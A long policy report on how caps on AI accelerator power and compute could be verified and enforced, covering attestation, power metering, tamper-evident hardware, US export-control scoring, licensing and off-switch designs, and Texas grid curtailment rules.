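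Public documents therefore do not show that an outsider can verify even the ceiling today. Fixing this might require only better documentation and perhaps one more measurement, which would be much easier than designing a new chip.

Attestation also does not cover chips that never send a report. An owner could submit reports from 10,000 capped accelerators while running 2,000 uncapped ones in another building. To catch this, a regulator would need a register of every chip sold to compare with the unique identifiers in the reports, and perhaps a way to check the chips' locations.

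### Intel's voltage lock

Intel has used attestation to report on a power-related control before. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a program's data even from the computer's administrator. In 2019, several research groups showed that an administrator could undermine this protection by changing the processor's voltage settings. Intel (2019) published an advisory that December, rated the problem as high severity, and gave computer makers new firmware that it says locks the voltage to its default settings.

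Intel then updated the baseline for SGX attestation. Its table of attestation responses lists the status "ConfigurationNeeded" for affected machines whose voltage control is unlocked. Someone about to send confidential data to such a machine can see this status and decide not to send it.

The attestation only has to show whether the voltage control is locked, and can leave out the voltage itself. Because the lock status is a yes-or-no fact, it is easy to compare with fixed reference values. An accelerator could similarly report that its maximum power was locked at the capped value.

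Attestation would partly make up for the weakness of locks that the owner controls, such as the configurable TDP lock, which lapses at every restart. It would reveal an owner who had not set the lock again, though it would not force the owner to do so.

Intel's experience also shows that such a change takes time. Intel said it could not control when computer makers released the new firmware. The company also describes grace periods for attestation updates, because immediately marking machines as out of date could cut off many users. A regulator that lowered a cap on running clusters would probably need a similar transition period.

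The precedent is limited because Intel was protecting SGX users, who could withhold their data from an unlocked machine. An AI developer training its own model on its own cluster has no such users, so a regulator would have to impose some other penalty for a failed attestation. In addition, Intel's lock applies to CPUs, and Nvidia's attestation list has no equivalent entry for accelerators.

### Where to measure the power

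An outsider could also look at how much power the accelerators use. The readings could come from the chip's own sensors, the server's management controller or an independent meter at the site.

The chip's sensors provide the most detail. Nvidia's tool displays the average power over the last second, the latest reading and, separately, the power used by the memory. It also counts how long the power cap has held the chip back. If that count kept rising while the chip drew a steady 500 watts, this would be good evidence of a 500-watt cap. But the outsider gets these readings through software that the owner administers, and Nvidia's manual does not describe any signature on them.

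Even unfalsified power readings may not be enough to reveal a cap. Caps of 500 and 600 watts did not change the power draw in the inference tests by Luo and colleagues, and the H200 in the Erlangen memory test drew more than its cap.

The management controller measures more of the server than GPU readings cover. On the two-GPU server that Luo and colleagues tested, it reported the power of the CPUs, memory and fans as well as the system total. During a coding task, the server drew 1,406 watts, 785 of them in the GPUs. Across all the workloads, GPU readings alone left out 41 to 45 per cent of the system's energy.

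However, a developer that owns its cluster also administers this controller. Petrie and Aarne warn that readings from a plug-in version may be easier to spoof because the module is not on the main data path. Nvidia supports attestation of the management controller's firmware, which could show that the controller was running approved code, but not that the power readings were accurate.

An independent meter, which inspectors could install and seal, is the hardest of the three for the owner to falsify. However, it measures only the total for whatever is connected to it. For a whole site, that total is roughly

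site power = *N* × (*p* + *o*)

where *N* is the number of accelerators, *p* the average power of each and *o* its share of the other equipment. With 300 watts of other equipment per chip, a reading of 10 megawatts could mean 10,000 chips at 700 watts, 12,500 at 500 watts or about 14,300 at 400 watts. Even if inspectors know *N*, an average of 500 watts per chip could come from capped chips working constantly or from uncapped chips that are often idle.

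| Source of readings | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's own sensors | Power and limits of each chip, and time held back by the cap | The owner's software delivers the readings |
| Management controller | Power of the whole server and some of its parts | The owner administers the controller |
| Independent site meter | Total electricity use | It cannot separate the number of chips from the power of each |

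### Combining the readings

The three sources are more useful together. Suppose an owner of 10,000 chips reports that each draws 500 watts when it actually draws 700. The site meter reads 10 megawatts, but the reported chip power adds up to only 5. The other equipment would have to use the remaining 5 megawatts, which is 500 watts per chip instead of the expected 300. Inspectors who had measured the site at a known power setting would notice that discrepancy of 200 watts per chip, though they might miss one of 20.

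The same check could expose a firmware flaw that attestation missed. If every chip's report showed the capped firmware, the site should draw at most about 8 megawatts. A steady draw of 10 megawatts would mean that many chips were exceeding the cap, the site had more chips than the owner had declared, or something else was using the electricity.

The owner could try to hide the breach by switching some chips off. Within 8 megawatts, it could run 8,000 uncapped chips at 700 watts each and leave 2,000 off. It would gain nothing, though, because in the matrix test 10,000 chips capped at 500 watts do as much work as about 8,300 uncapped ones. With a 200-watt cap, the owner would gain a lot by cheating. The site should then draw 5 megawatts, which is enough to run 5,000 uncapped chips, while 10,000 capped chips would do only as much language-model training as 3,200 uncapped ones. Inspectors would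 therefore need meters on individual racks or servers to enforce a severe cap.

Petrie and Aarne propose taking the measurement closer to the accelerator. They consider power data difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment, and suggest using it to check other measurements. They mention an existing prototype that uses high-resolution power readings. Such a device would still need protection from tampering.

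### Detecting training from its power use

Most proposals to monitor power under an AI agreement aim to find large clusters or to determine whether a known cluster is training a model, rather than to check a cap. Ansari considers power monitoring ready for rough detection because data centres already meter their electricity and large training runs draw high power for long periods. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would use more than 60 times as much.

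High power use does not prove that a cluster is training AI. Climate simulations and molecular modelling can also keep a large computer busy for weeks. In his April 2026 review, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection mistakes other work for training. He thinks researchers need to establish these error rates before regulators can base decisions on power readings.

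Combining power data with other signals improves the results. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results came from cooperative settings, and researchers had not systematically tested whether the classifiers would still work if an owner deliberately disguised its training.

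A classifier that is 95 per cent accurate could still produce mostly false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large computing sites were training AI models, and the classifier were wrong 5 per cent of the time for both kinds of site, it would correctly flag 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980. Only 28 per cent of its alarms would be real. An agency could use such a system to decide where to send inspectors, but an alarm alone would be poor grounds for accusing a rival of breaking a treaty.

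Checking a cap at a declared cluster is easier in one respect, because inspectors already know that the site has accelerators and can compare its power draw with an agreed maximum without identifying the workload.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

All this evidence depends on the chips and meters being physically intact. Ansari's preferred standard is tamper-evident hardware, which, unlike tamper-proof hardware, does not have to prevent interference.

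Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to verify how an owner has used its chips. They expect tamper-evident enclosures to be simpler and quicker to build than ones that respond to an attack. Inspectors could use seals and round-the-clock cameras, as in nuclear monitoring, and data centres usually have cameras already. Individual seals are imperfect, and some from the Cold War can reportedly be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

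They also describe an enclosure that would disable attestation if someone tampered with it. The chip would derive a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting the mesh would change those properties and destroy the key, so the chip could no longer sign valid reports.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If the owner has altered a share *q* of them, and examining an altered chip always reveals the change, then

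chance of missing the tampering = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of chips examined at random. If the owner has altered a tenth of its chips, a sample of 29 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If the examination finds only half of all alterations, the sample has to be 59. An owner that wanted to speed up one large training run would probably have to alter nearly all the chips in it, because the slowest chip sets the pace. A handful of examinations would then be enough.

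A higher chance of detection reduces the penalty needed for deterrence. For the owner who could gain $66 million, raising that chance from 10 to 95 per cent cuts the necessary penalty from $660 million to about $70 million.

Random sampling does not help against supply-chain compromise, which Ansari considers a more serious danger from states than tampering with individual chips. If someone inserted a backdoor during design or manufacture, every chip would have it and none would show signs of later tampering.

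Tamper evidence also reveals a lifted cap only when someone inspects the hardware, so the delay before an inspection matters. An owner that lifted a 500-watt cap for a month would gain about as much extra computation as the cluster does in six days under that cap. With a 200-watt cap, the gain would be about two months' worth.

An openly adversarial owner would not care about leaving evidence of tampering, so for guarantees about future use, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when it detects an attack. In April 2025, they counted four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, a certification standard for security hardware that covers such defences. Those devices protect cryptographic processors, and engineers would have to adapt the enclosures to fit accelerators and let out far more heat.

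## What the law counts, and who may set the limit

The fifth premise is that someone has the authority to set the cap and that owners will accept capped chips. The nearest existing law is US export control, which has led Nvidia to design slower chips for China several times. Its limits are based on a chip's arithmetic speed, and lowering the power setting does not change the figure used.

### How export law scores a chip

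The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, lists AI chips under an entry called 3A090. The entry depends mainly on a score called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

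MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the peak speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's number formats give different TPPs, the highest one counts. Extra speed from sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros, does not count.

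A chip falls into the stricter category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The second category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a density below 5.92 that have either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

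| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | about 2,400 (2,368) |
| A100 and A800 | 312 | about 5,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 989 | about 15,800 |
| B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 |

Nvidia made the H20 for China and evidently designed it around the two thresholds in 3A090.b. The chip has a TPP just under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just short of both. The US government still required a licence for it from April 2025, because of its memory and interconnect speeds.

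### Why a lower power setting leaves the score unchanged

Under the rule, exporters calculate MacTOPS at its "maximum value theoretically possible", which the Bureau assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. An H100 capped at the factory at 400 watts therefore has the same TPP as one capped at 700 watts.

Even if the Bureau counted the speed of a capped chip, the H100 would need a very low cap to fall below the TPP threshold of 4,800. In the Erlangen tests, it kept 32 per cent of its language-model training speed at 200 watts. The same share of its TPP is about 5,100, which is still above the threshold.

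A lower power ceiling is a harder case than a lower setting, because the owner cannot raise the ceiling. But a chip with a ceiling in watts can still reach its highest clock speed on work that draws little power, and its theoretical peak performance depends on that speed. To lower the TPP, the vendor would have to reduce the maximum clock speed or the number of working arithmetic units, and publish a lower peak. The slower plug-in version of the H100, for example, has a TPP of only about 12,000.

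If firmware alone held the clock down, the two halves of the rule could conflict. The manufacturer's brochure would give the lower speed, while the silicon's theoretical maximum would arguably still be the higher one. The entry has no clause on firmware limits to resolve this, so a vendor would be wise to ask the Bureau for a ruling before shipping.

### Performance that someone could unlock

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, did deal with unlocking. It applied to fast chips that had, or could be programmed to have, 600 gigabytes a second or more of bandwidth to other chips. This explains why Nvidia said that the A800, which has 400 gigabytes a second, could not be programmed to exceed the limit.

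The A800 complied with the rules for about a year. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau replaced the old criteria with simpler ones based on TPP and performance density. The A800 had the A100's full arithmetic speed and so a TPP of about 5,000, which brought it back under export controls. The Bureau dropped the wording about programming along with the connection-speed test, and the theoretical maximum now serves a similar purpose.

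The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also clarified the controls on certain software keys. The official abstract, as reproduced by the data site AI Analytics, describes them as keys that allow the use of items such as software tools. A code that raised an accelerator's power cap might count as such a key, and the Bureau could then control it separately from the chip. That would suit a cap set by the vendor, but the abstract does not mention performance limits.

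None of these rules exempts a chip because its firmware slows it down. RAND has proposed an exemption for chips with built-in limits, but the US government has not published one.

Since January 2026, the rules have required some exporters to report a chip's power consumption, but they do not limit it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that applies for certain licences to sell to China must state the chip's "peak power consumption at max TPP" and explain any change in the model's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory then tests a sample of each shipment to confirm that the TPP, memory bandwidth, connection speed and memory capacity are no higher than the application states. The rule does not require the laboratory to check power. A regulator could use the same procedure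 to verify a power ceiling, since the testing already takes place before export and outside the buyer's control.

### Cards cut to fit the threshold

The entry does not apply to chips with a TPP under 4,800 if the vendor neither designs nor markets them for data centres. Nvidia has twice reduced the TPP of a top gaming card to bring it under that threshold.

The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11 per cent fewer cores and a power rating of 425 watts instead of 450. At the same rated clock speed, its TPP is about 4,700, so an owner could exceed 4,800 by overclocking the card about 2 per cent. Some press reports around the launch said that Nvidia had restricted overclocking. The current text does not clearly require such a restriction, because it calculates TPP from the highest clock speed the manufacturer advertises, which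 does not include an owner's overclock.

The RTX 5090 D, from January 2025, is closer to a vendor-set limit. It has the same number of general-purpose cores as the ordinary RTX 5090 and the same 575-watt rating, but Nvidia advertises it at 2,375 trillion AI operations a second instead of 3,352. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Halving them to remove the effect of sparsity and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of about 4,750 for the 5090 D and about 6,700 for the ordinary card. Nvidia has not explained how it reduced the performance. If it used firmware, US officials tolerated a firmware limit in practice, though they have published no decision to that effect. Either way, the limit that satisfied the law reduced the card's arithmetic speed without changing its power rating.

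### Selling to China in December 2026

Until January 2026 the Bureau presumed that it would deny licences for advanced AI chips bound for China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet these conditions. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that officials set the limit to include chips already on the market.

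The B200 fails both tests. Halving its arithmetic speed would cut its TPP to 18,000, but its memory bandwidth of almost 8,000 gigabytes a second would still disqualify it. A power cap would reduce that bandwidth little, since it mainly slows the arithmetic units.

Other conditions make it hard for a chip slowed specially for China to qualify. The model must have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The total TPP of that model exported to China and Macau must also be no more than half the total shipped to American customers, so a model that has not shipped to American customers cannot qualify. The policy thus favours older full-speed chips over new restricted ones.

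Exporters must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that the Chinese buyer screens its remote users. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* connects the policy to a 25 per cent tariff, which the chips incur when they enter the United States on their way to China. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to China and Macau. Chips for Chinese companies' offices and data centres elsewhere still require licences, and the Bureau still presumes denial. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes the guidance in which the Bureau confirmed this licence requirement.

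A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computation to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, and sites that operate as one data centre are counted together, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

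Each H100 counts for about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach that threshold. The threshold is the closest US export law comes to limiting a training cluster, because it applies to the chips' combined total rather than to each chip separately. But the total is based on each chip's theoretical maximum performance, so a data centre could not serve more Chinese customers by capping its accelerators at 500 watts.

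China imposes limits of its own. In July 2026 it planned to let leading AI companies buy H200s if they applied for approval and justified the number, and the total might be below 200,000 (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). A US official told Congress that month that very few had shipped (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August, but most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

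### Who could set a ceiling

Nvidia could set a lower power limit on its own chips now. It holds the signing key and needs no special legal authority to sell a slower product. But it has little reason to do so alone, because customers could switch to AMD or to the chips that cloud companies design for themselves.

The US government could require a power ceiling, at least on exported chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and issue rules without the usual notice and comment period. The conditions in the January policy suggest that the Bureau could also make a ceiling a condition of a licence. But this authority does not cover chips that an American developer buys and uses in the United States. Slowing the leading American clusters would require a different law, and the bill that proposed throttling in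 July 2026 applied to models, not chips.

The government's stated aims also suggest that it would not favor a general cap. In January the Bureau justified its policy as necessary to maintain American technological superiority. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to stop companies in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) pairs that aim with promoting American technology around the world. It also attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so the Bureau might not decide where to set a ceiling.

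The main proposal in Congress for hardware controls is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop chip smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them illegally. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, including periodic inspections. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that inspections announced in advance would give owners time to move chips.

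The act had not become law by early December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. The quoted text would not let the government slow a chip down, but the requirement would establish that Congress can dictate what a vendor builds into an exported accelerator.

Nvidia publicly opposes building remote controls into its GPUs. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He argued that such features would damage trust in American technology and that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He rejected the comparison with features for finding or wiping a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those.

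Nvidia seems to have been more relaxed about tracking in private. Foster said in November 2026 that its representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could implement the act's measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account. Foster's claim is about feasibility, so it doesn't contradict Reber, who argued about whether hidden controls are wise.

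China's government objected before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and to supply documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that remote shutdown was already feasible. Reber's statement followed five days later. Beijing can in practice veto any ceiling on chips for the Chinese market by refusing to approve their import.

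No international body has authority over accelerators, though Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would create one. Some researchers want several parties to share control of the chip. Petrie and Aarne's open-source processor would let rival governments inspect the same design, and related work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes sending chips international rules as cryptographically signed updates.

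Control over the limit would depend on whose signatures a chip requires. Suppose an Nvidia chip accepts a new ceiling only if Nvidia, the United States and China have all signed it. Washington could not secretly slow Chinese clusters, and neither government could exempt its own developers by itself. But any of the three could block a change that the others considered urgent. If two signatures were enough, Nvidia and the US government could secretly slow Chinese clusters.

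### Control after the sale and limits before it

Reber and Beijing object mainly to control that someone can exercise after the sale. The owner of a chip with a remote switch depends on whoever controls the switch to behave well and keep hackers out. In a crisis, a foreign government could disable machines that hospitals or banks were using.

A ceiling fixed at the factory avoids this. If the chip accepts no new value, nobody can command it to slow down, and someone who stole the signing key could not use the ceiling to shut it down. The limit can also appear on the datasheet, so the buyer knows what it is paying for. The H20's reduced speed was such a limit, and Chinese companies still bought the chip in large numbers. When the Chinese regulator questioned Nvidia, its stated concern was hidden control, even though the speed reduction was public.

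Both designs face other objections. A buyer that distrusts the vendor cannot easily prove that a chip with an announced ceiling has no hidden switch. Slower chips also give customers a reason to buy from other vendors. James reports that Chinese chips had largely taken over the domestic market by the time the H200 arrived, so Nvidia might now lose the sale over a limit that buyers tolerated in 2024.

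Fixing the ceiling also means that nobody could lower it in an emergency, an option that supporters of a cap would want. Firmware updates that the owner is free to decline are a compromise, but a compulsory update would raise Reber's objection again.

### What owners need from power settings

Owners have practical reasons to keep some control over power. They lower it when cooling fails or the electricity company asks for a cut, and raise it afterwards. A lock on the power setting would prevent this, and might make the grid less stable if clusters could not reduce their demand quickly.

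A ceiling only removes the settings above it, so owners could still adjust their accelerators' power below it as conditions changed. They are also used to buying chips whose maximum power varies by product.

Owners would therefore probably accept a moderate cap with little protest, particularly where electricity is scarce. They would likely resist a cap low enough to slow training severely, and no existing US export rule would require them to accept it.

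## Limits built for governance, and limits on the whole site

Researchers have designed other limits specifically to bind a chip's owner, and electricity networks already limit how much a whole data centre can draw.

Ansari sorts his 20 mechanisms into seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement, and rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The list includes power monitoring but not a firmware power cap. The enforcement mechanisms he considers deployable today are administrative, such as export controls, reporting rules and cloud companies refusing customers. Enforcement mechanisms that would act inside the chip still need research or are speculative, but the controls for a power cap already exist.

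### Licences that run out

Unlike a power cap, which stays in force until someone raises it, a licence expires unless someone renews it. In a 2024 working paper, Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed offline licensing. As Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence has expired drops to 1 per cent of its computing performance. A cluster of 10,000 unlicensed H100s would do the work of 100 licensed ones, and the 29-day training run in the earlier example would take almost eight years. Even with a 200-watt cap, the H100 kept 32 per cent of its training speed.

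In designs of this kind, the chip checks a cryptographically signed certificate that a regulator periodically renews. The owner can pass the certificate to the chip, so the chip does not need an internet connection. Expiry also works on chips that the regulator cannot find, because no command has to reach them.

Owners of clusters that are already running can decline a firmware update that lowers the power ceiling. If their accelerators required a licence, a regulator could refuse to renew it until the owner installed the update. Petrie and Aarne think new firmware might add a licence requirement to existing accelerators, and each renewal would depend on evidence that the owner has followed the rules. Because the chips only run signed firmware, this would probably need substantial help from their designers. The owner would also have to install the first version that required a licence, so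 the regulator would have this leverage only over owners who had already cooperated once.

RAND's paper noted that offline licensing resembles Intel On Demand, but nobody has yet built a version for governing accelerators. O'Gara and colleagues also describe offline licensing as a future option. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, and a power ceiling fixed at the factory avoids that objection.

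### Off-switches spread across the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a chip with thousands of small security blocks, each of which would control an essential operation and stop performing it without a current licence. Since a fault in any part of the chip can spoil the whole computation, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

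Each block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on:

allowance = operations licensed since start-up − operations performed since start-up

The block works only while this number is above zero. An authority could presumably use the allowance to slow a chip as well as stop it. An H100 doing useful work at 40 per cent of its peak rate performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. If each daily licence covered half that amount, the chip would be idle for half the day, whatever its power draw. Unlike with a power cap, the authority would not have to work out how watts translate into speed for each model and workload.

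The paper does not settle who would issue the licences, but suggests domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement. Whoever held the signing keys would have to protect them from theft and loss. A thief could license any chip without limit, and if every copy of the keys were destroyed, the chips would be permanently disabled. The paper proposes keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. It also suggests making licences valid for days, so that a network failure would not immediately stop legitimate work.

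The blocks would take up little space. Ten thousand of them would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. But a vendor would have to include them when designing the chip, so they could not be added to accelerators already in service. Ansari rates the idea as needing research and development.

A regulator might want something milder than a shutdown. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated hardware limits with no software-visible interface on an A100 running AI inference, and cut its performance by up to 80 per cent. They set aside clock-frequency throttling because it also slows other work, a drawback that power caps share.

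### Counting a run's operations

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could limit a training run's total computation, which a power cap cannot do. An early description, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that there be no practical way to bypass the check and keep the device usable, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. A power ceiling fixed at the factory might come close to meeting the first requirement, but it fails the second.

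The design Petrie and Aarne describe has two main parts: a guarantee processor that monitors the accelerator, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor could count FLOP, compare the total with a limit and block further work. It would accept a new rule only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it. Some changes could require more approvals than others, and an update could alter the approval rules for later updates.

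A limit on each chip's operation count would have the same gap as a power cap. Suppose a treaty allows 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, and each of 10,000 chips may perform 10²⁰. An owner with 100,000 such chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP without any chip exceeding its limit. The guarantee processors therefore need to exchange authenticated messages and keep a joint count for the job. With a joint count, buying more chips, running them for longer or using more efficient ones would not raise the permitted total.

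Petrie and Aarne hope to keep the burden on developers small. As a rough guide, they suggest that flexHEGs should add 1 or 2 per cent to costs in ordinary use, or 5 per cent where regulation requires them. Permitted work could run at close to full speed.

The designs differ mainly in where the new hardware goes:

- Building it into the accelerator would give the best security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add it to all leading models, and that older chips would remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Had the work begun when they published in April 2025, the changeover would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.
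- Retrofitting it would be faster. One option is to replace the card that connects an accelerator to the network with one that also checks the rules. Another company might be able to make that card without the accelerator vendor's help.

Ansari points out that a guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of scattered blocks, but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much checking all of a chip's traffic would slow it down. The designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

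A cheaper approach would adapt existing counters. Ansari reports, citing RAND's paper, that the H100 can already count its operations, memory accesses and data traffic, and that a licence could set maximum values for those counts. He considers this the weakest option against a hostile owner because engineers built the counters for debugging and software can access them. He would use them for domestic regulation of cooperative companies and keep guarantee processors for international agreements.

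### Limiting how many chips work together

RAND's "fixed set" would restrict the size of a cluster by letting data move at full speed only among chips authorised in advance. Connections to any other chip would be slow.

This could hamper large-scale training because the chips have to share their results at every step. The US government has asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second outside an authorised group. Nvidia's A800 could send 400 gigabytes a second. One full set of updates for an 8-billion-parameter model, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 16 gigabytes. Sending it once would take 0.04 seconds at the A800's speed and 16 seconds at the proposed limit. Real systems divide and overlap these transfers, but that could not easily make up for a 400-fold reduction. Work that fits within one authorised group would not slow down, so the limit could leave much ordinary inference unaffected.

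An owner can add more chips under a power cap, but a fixed set makes chips outside the set much less useful for the same training run. New training methods are weakening that effect. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but Al Ramiah and colleagues already doubt the long-term value of networking limits for this reason. No published analysis gives a bandwidth limit that would stop leading training runs while permitting legitimate scientific computing.

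Ansari considers restrictions built into the chip speculative. The H100 already has fast links within a group of chips, but no governance rule slows its links outside the group. He thinks limits on cluster size could come sooner in the surrounding infrastructure.

### The grid connection as a power cap

A limit on a data centre's electricity supply would not depend on the chips' firmware, because changing a setting on an accelerator does not enlarge the site's connection to the grid. The electricity arrives through transformers, cables and circuit breakers with fixed ratings, under a contract that limits how much the site may draw. The owner usually controls the equipment inside the site, while the electricity company controls the grid connection and meters the electricity supplied.

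A site limit also addresses the main weakness of a cap on each chip: the owner can compensate by adding accelerators. Under a site limit, any added accelerators have to share the same total power. The owner can still choose the most productive power setting, as Meta did, but the gain is limited, and many large developers will already have done this.

Getting a larger grid connection can take years. In June 2026, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's grid operator, began studying a group of large connection requests together in a process called Batch Zero. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that ERCOT expected to publish the final transmission plan for that group in autumn 2027. A grid connection can therefore limit a site's power for a year or more, even though nobody designed it to restrain AI.

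### What Texas requires of large sites

Texas wrote some of these controls into law with *S.B. No. 6* (Senate Bill 6), which took effect in June 2025. Its connection standards apply to new or expanded connections that would bring a single site's total load above 75 megawatts, unless the state's Public Utility Commission sets a lower threshold. That is enough power to run roughly 75,000 H100s.

The law provides for several kinds of reduction, or curtailment:

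- Some large customers have backup generators that can cover at least half of their demand but cannot send power to the grid. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy, it may have these customers ordered to start the generators or reduce their load.
- For most large customers connected at high voltage after 31 December 2025, the electricity company must have a way to cut their supply when ERCOT orders forced cuts to protect the grid. It must install any equipment this needs before connecting the customer.
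- ERCOT must also set up a service that pays customers of at least 75 megawatts to reduce their demand voluntarily, with at least 24 hours' notice.

Large customers that share a connection with an existing power station follow a separate procedure, for which the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2026) adopted a detailed rule. ERCOT has 120 days to study the arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions.

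Outside emergencies, a data centre can use all the power its contract allows, so none of these provisions permanently limits computation. But the law gives public bodies the authority to cut a large site's electricity without the vendor's help or access to the chips, and it requires the equipment needed to do so.

### The Texas rules in 2026

The first major test was a 260-megawatt AI data centre that its developers planned with Google beside a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. Another data centre of about the same size already shared the wind farm's connection. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* reports that the commission approved the project on 24 July 2026 on condition that the new data centre could disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. It would receive no compensation for disconnecting.

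The developers objected that the two data centres together would have to give up 525.5 megawatts, about twice the wind farm's capacity. The commission answered that if only one stopped, the other could use all the wind farm's output, leaving none for the grid. The developers also warned that rapid shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk they had accepted in return for a faster connection. Its conditions also bind future owners and come up for review after three to five years. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, described the order as a possible template for other large sites that take power directly from a generator.

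Another option under Batch Zero, more like a power cap, sets a firm limit on a site's net draw from the grid. White & Case suggest that some developers may prefer it to the curtailment conditions.

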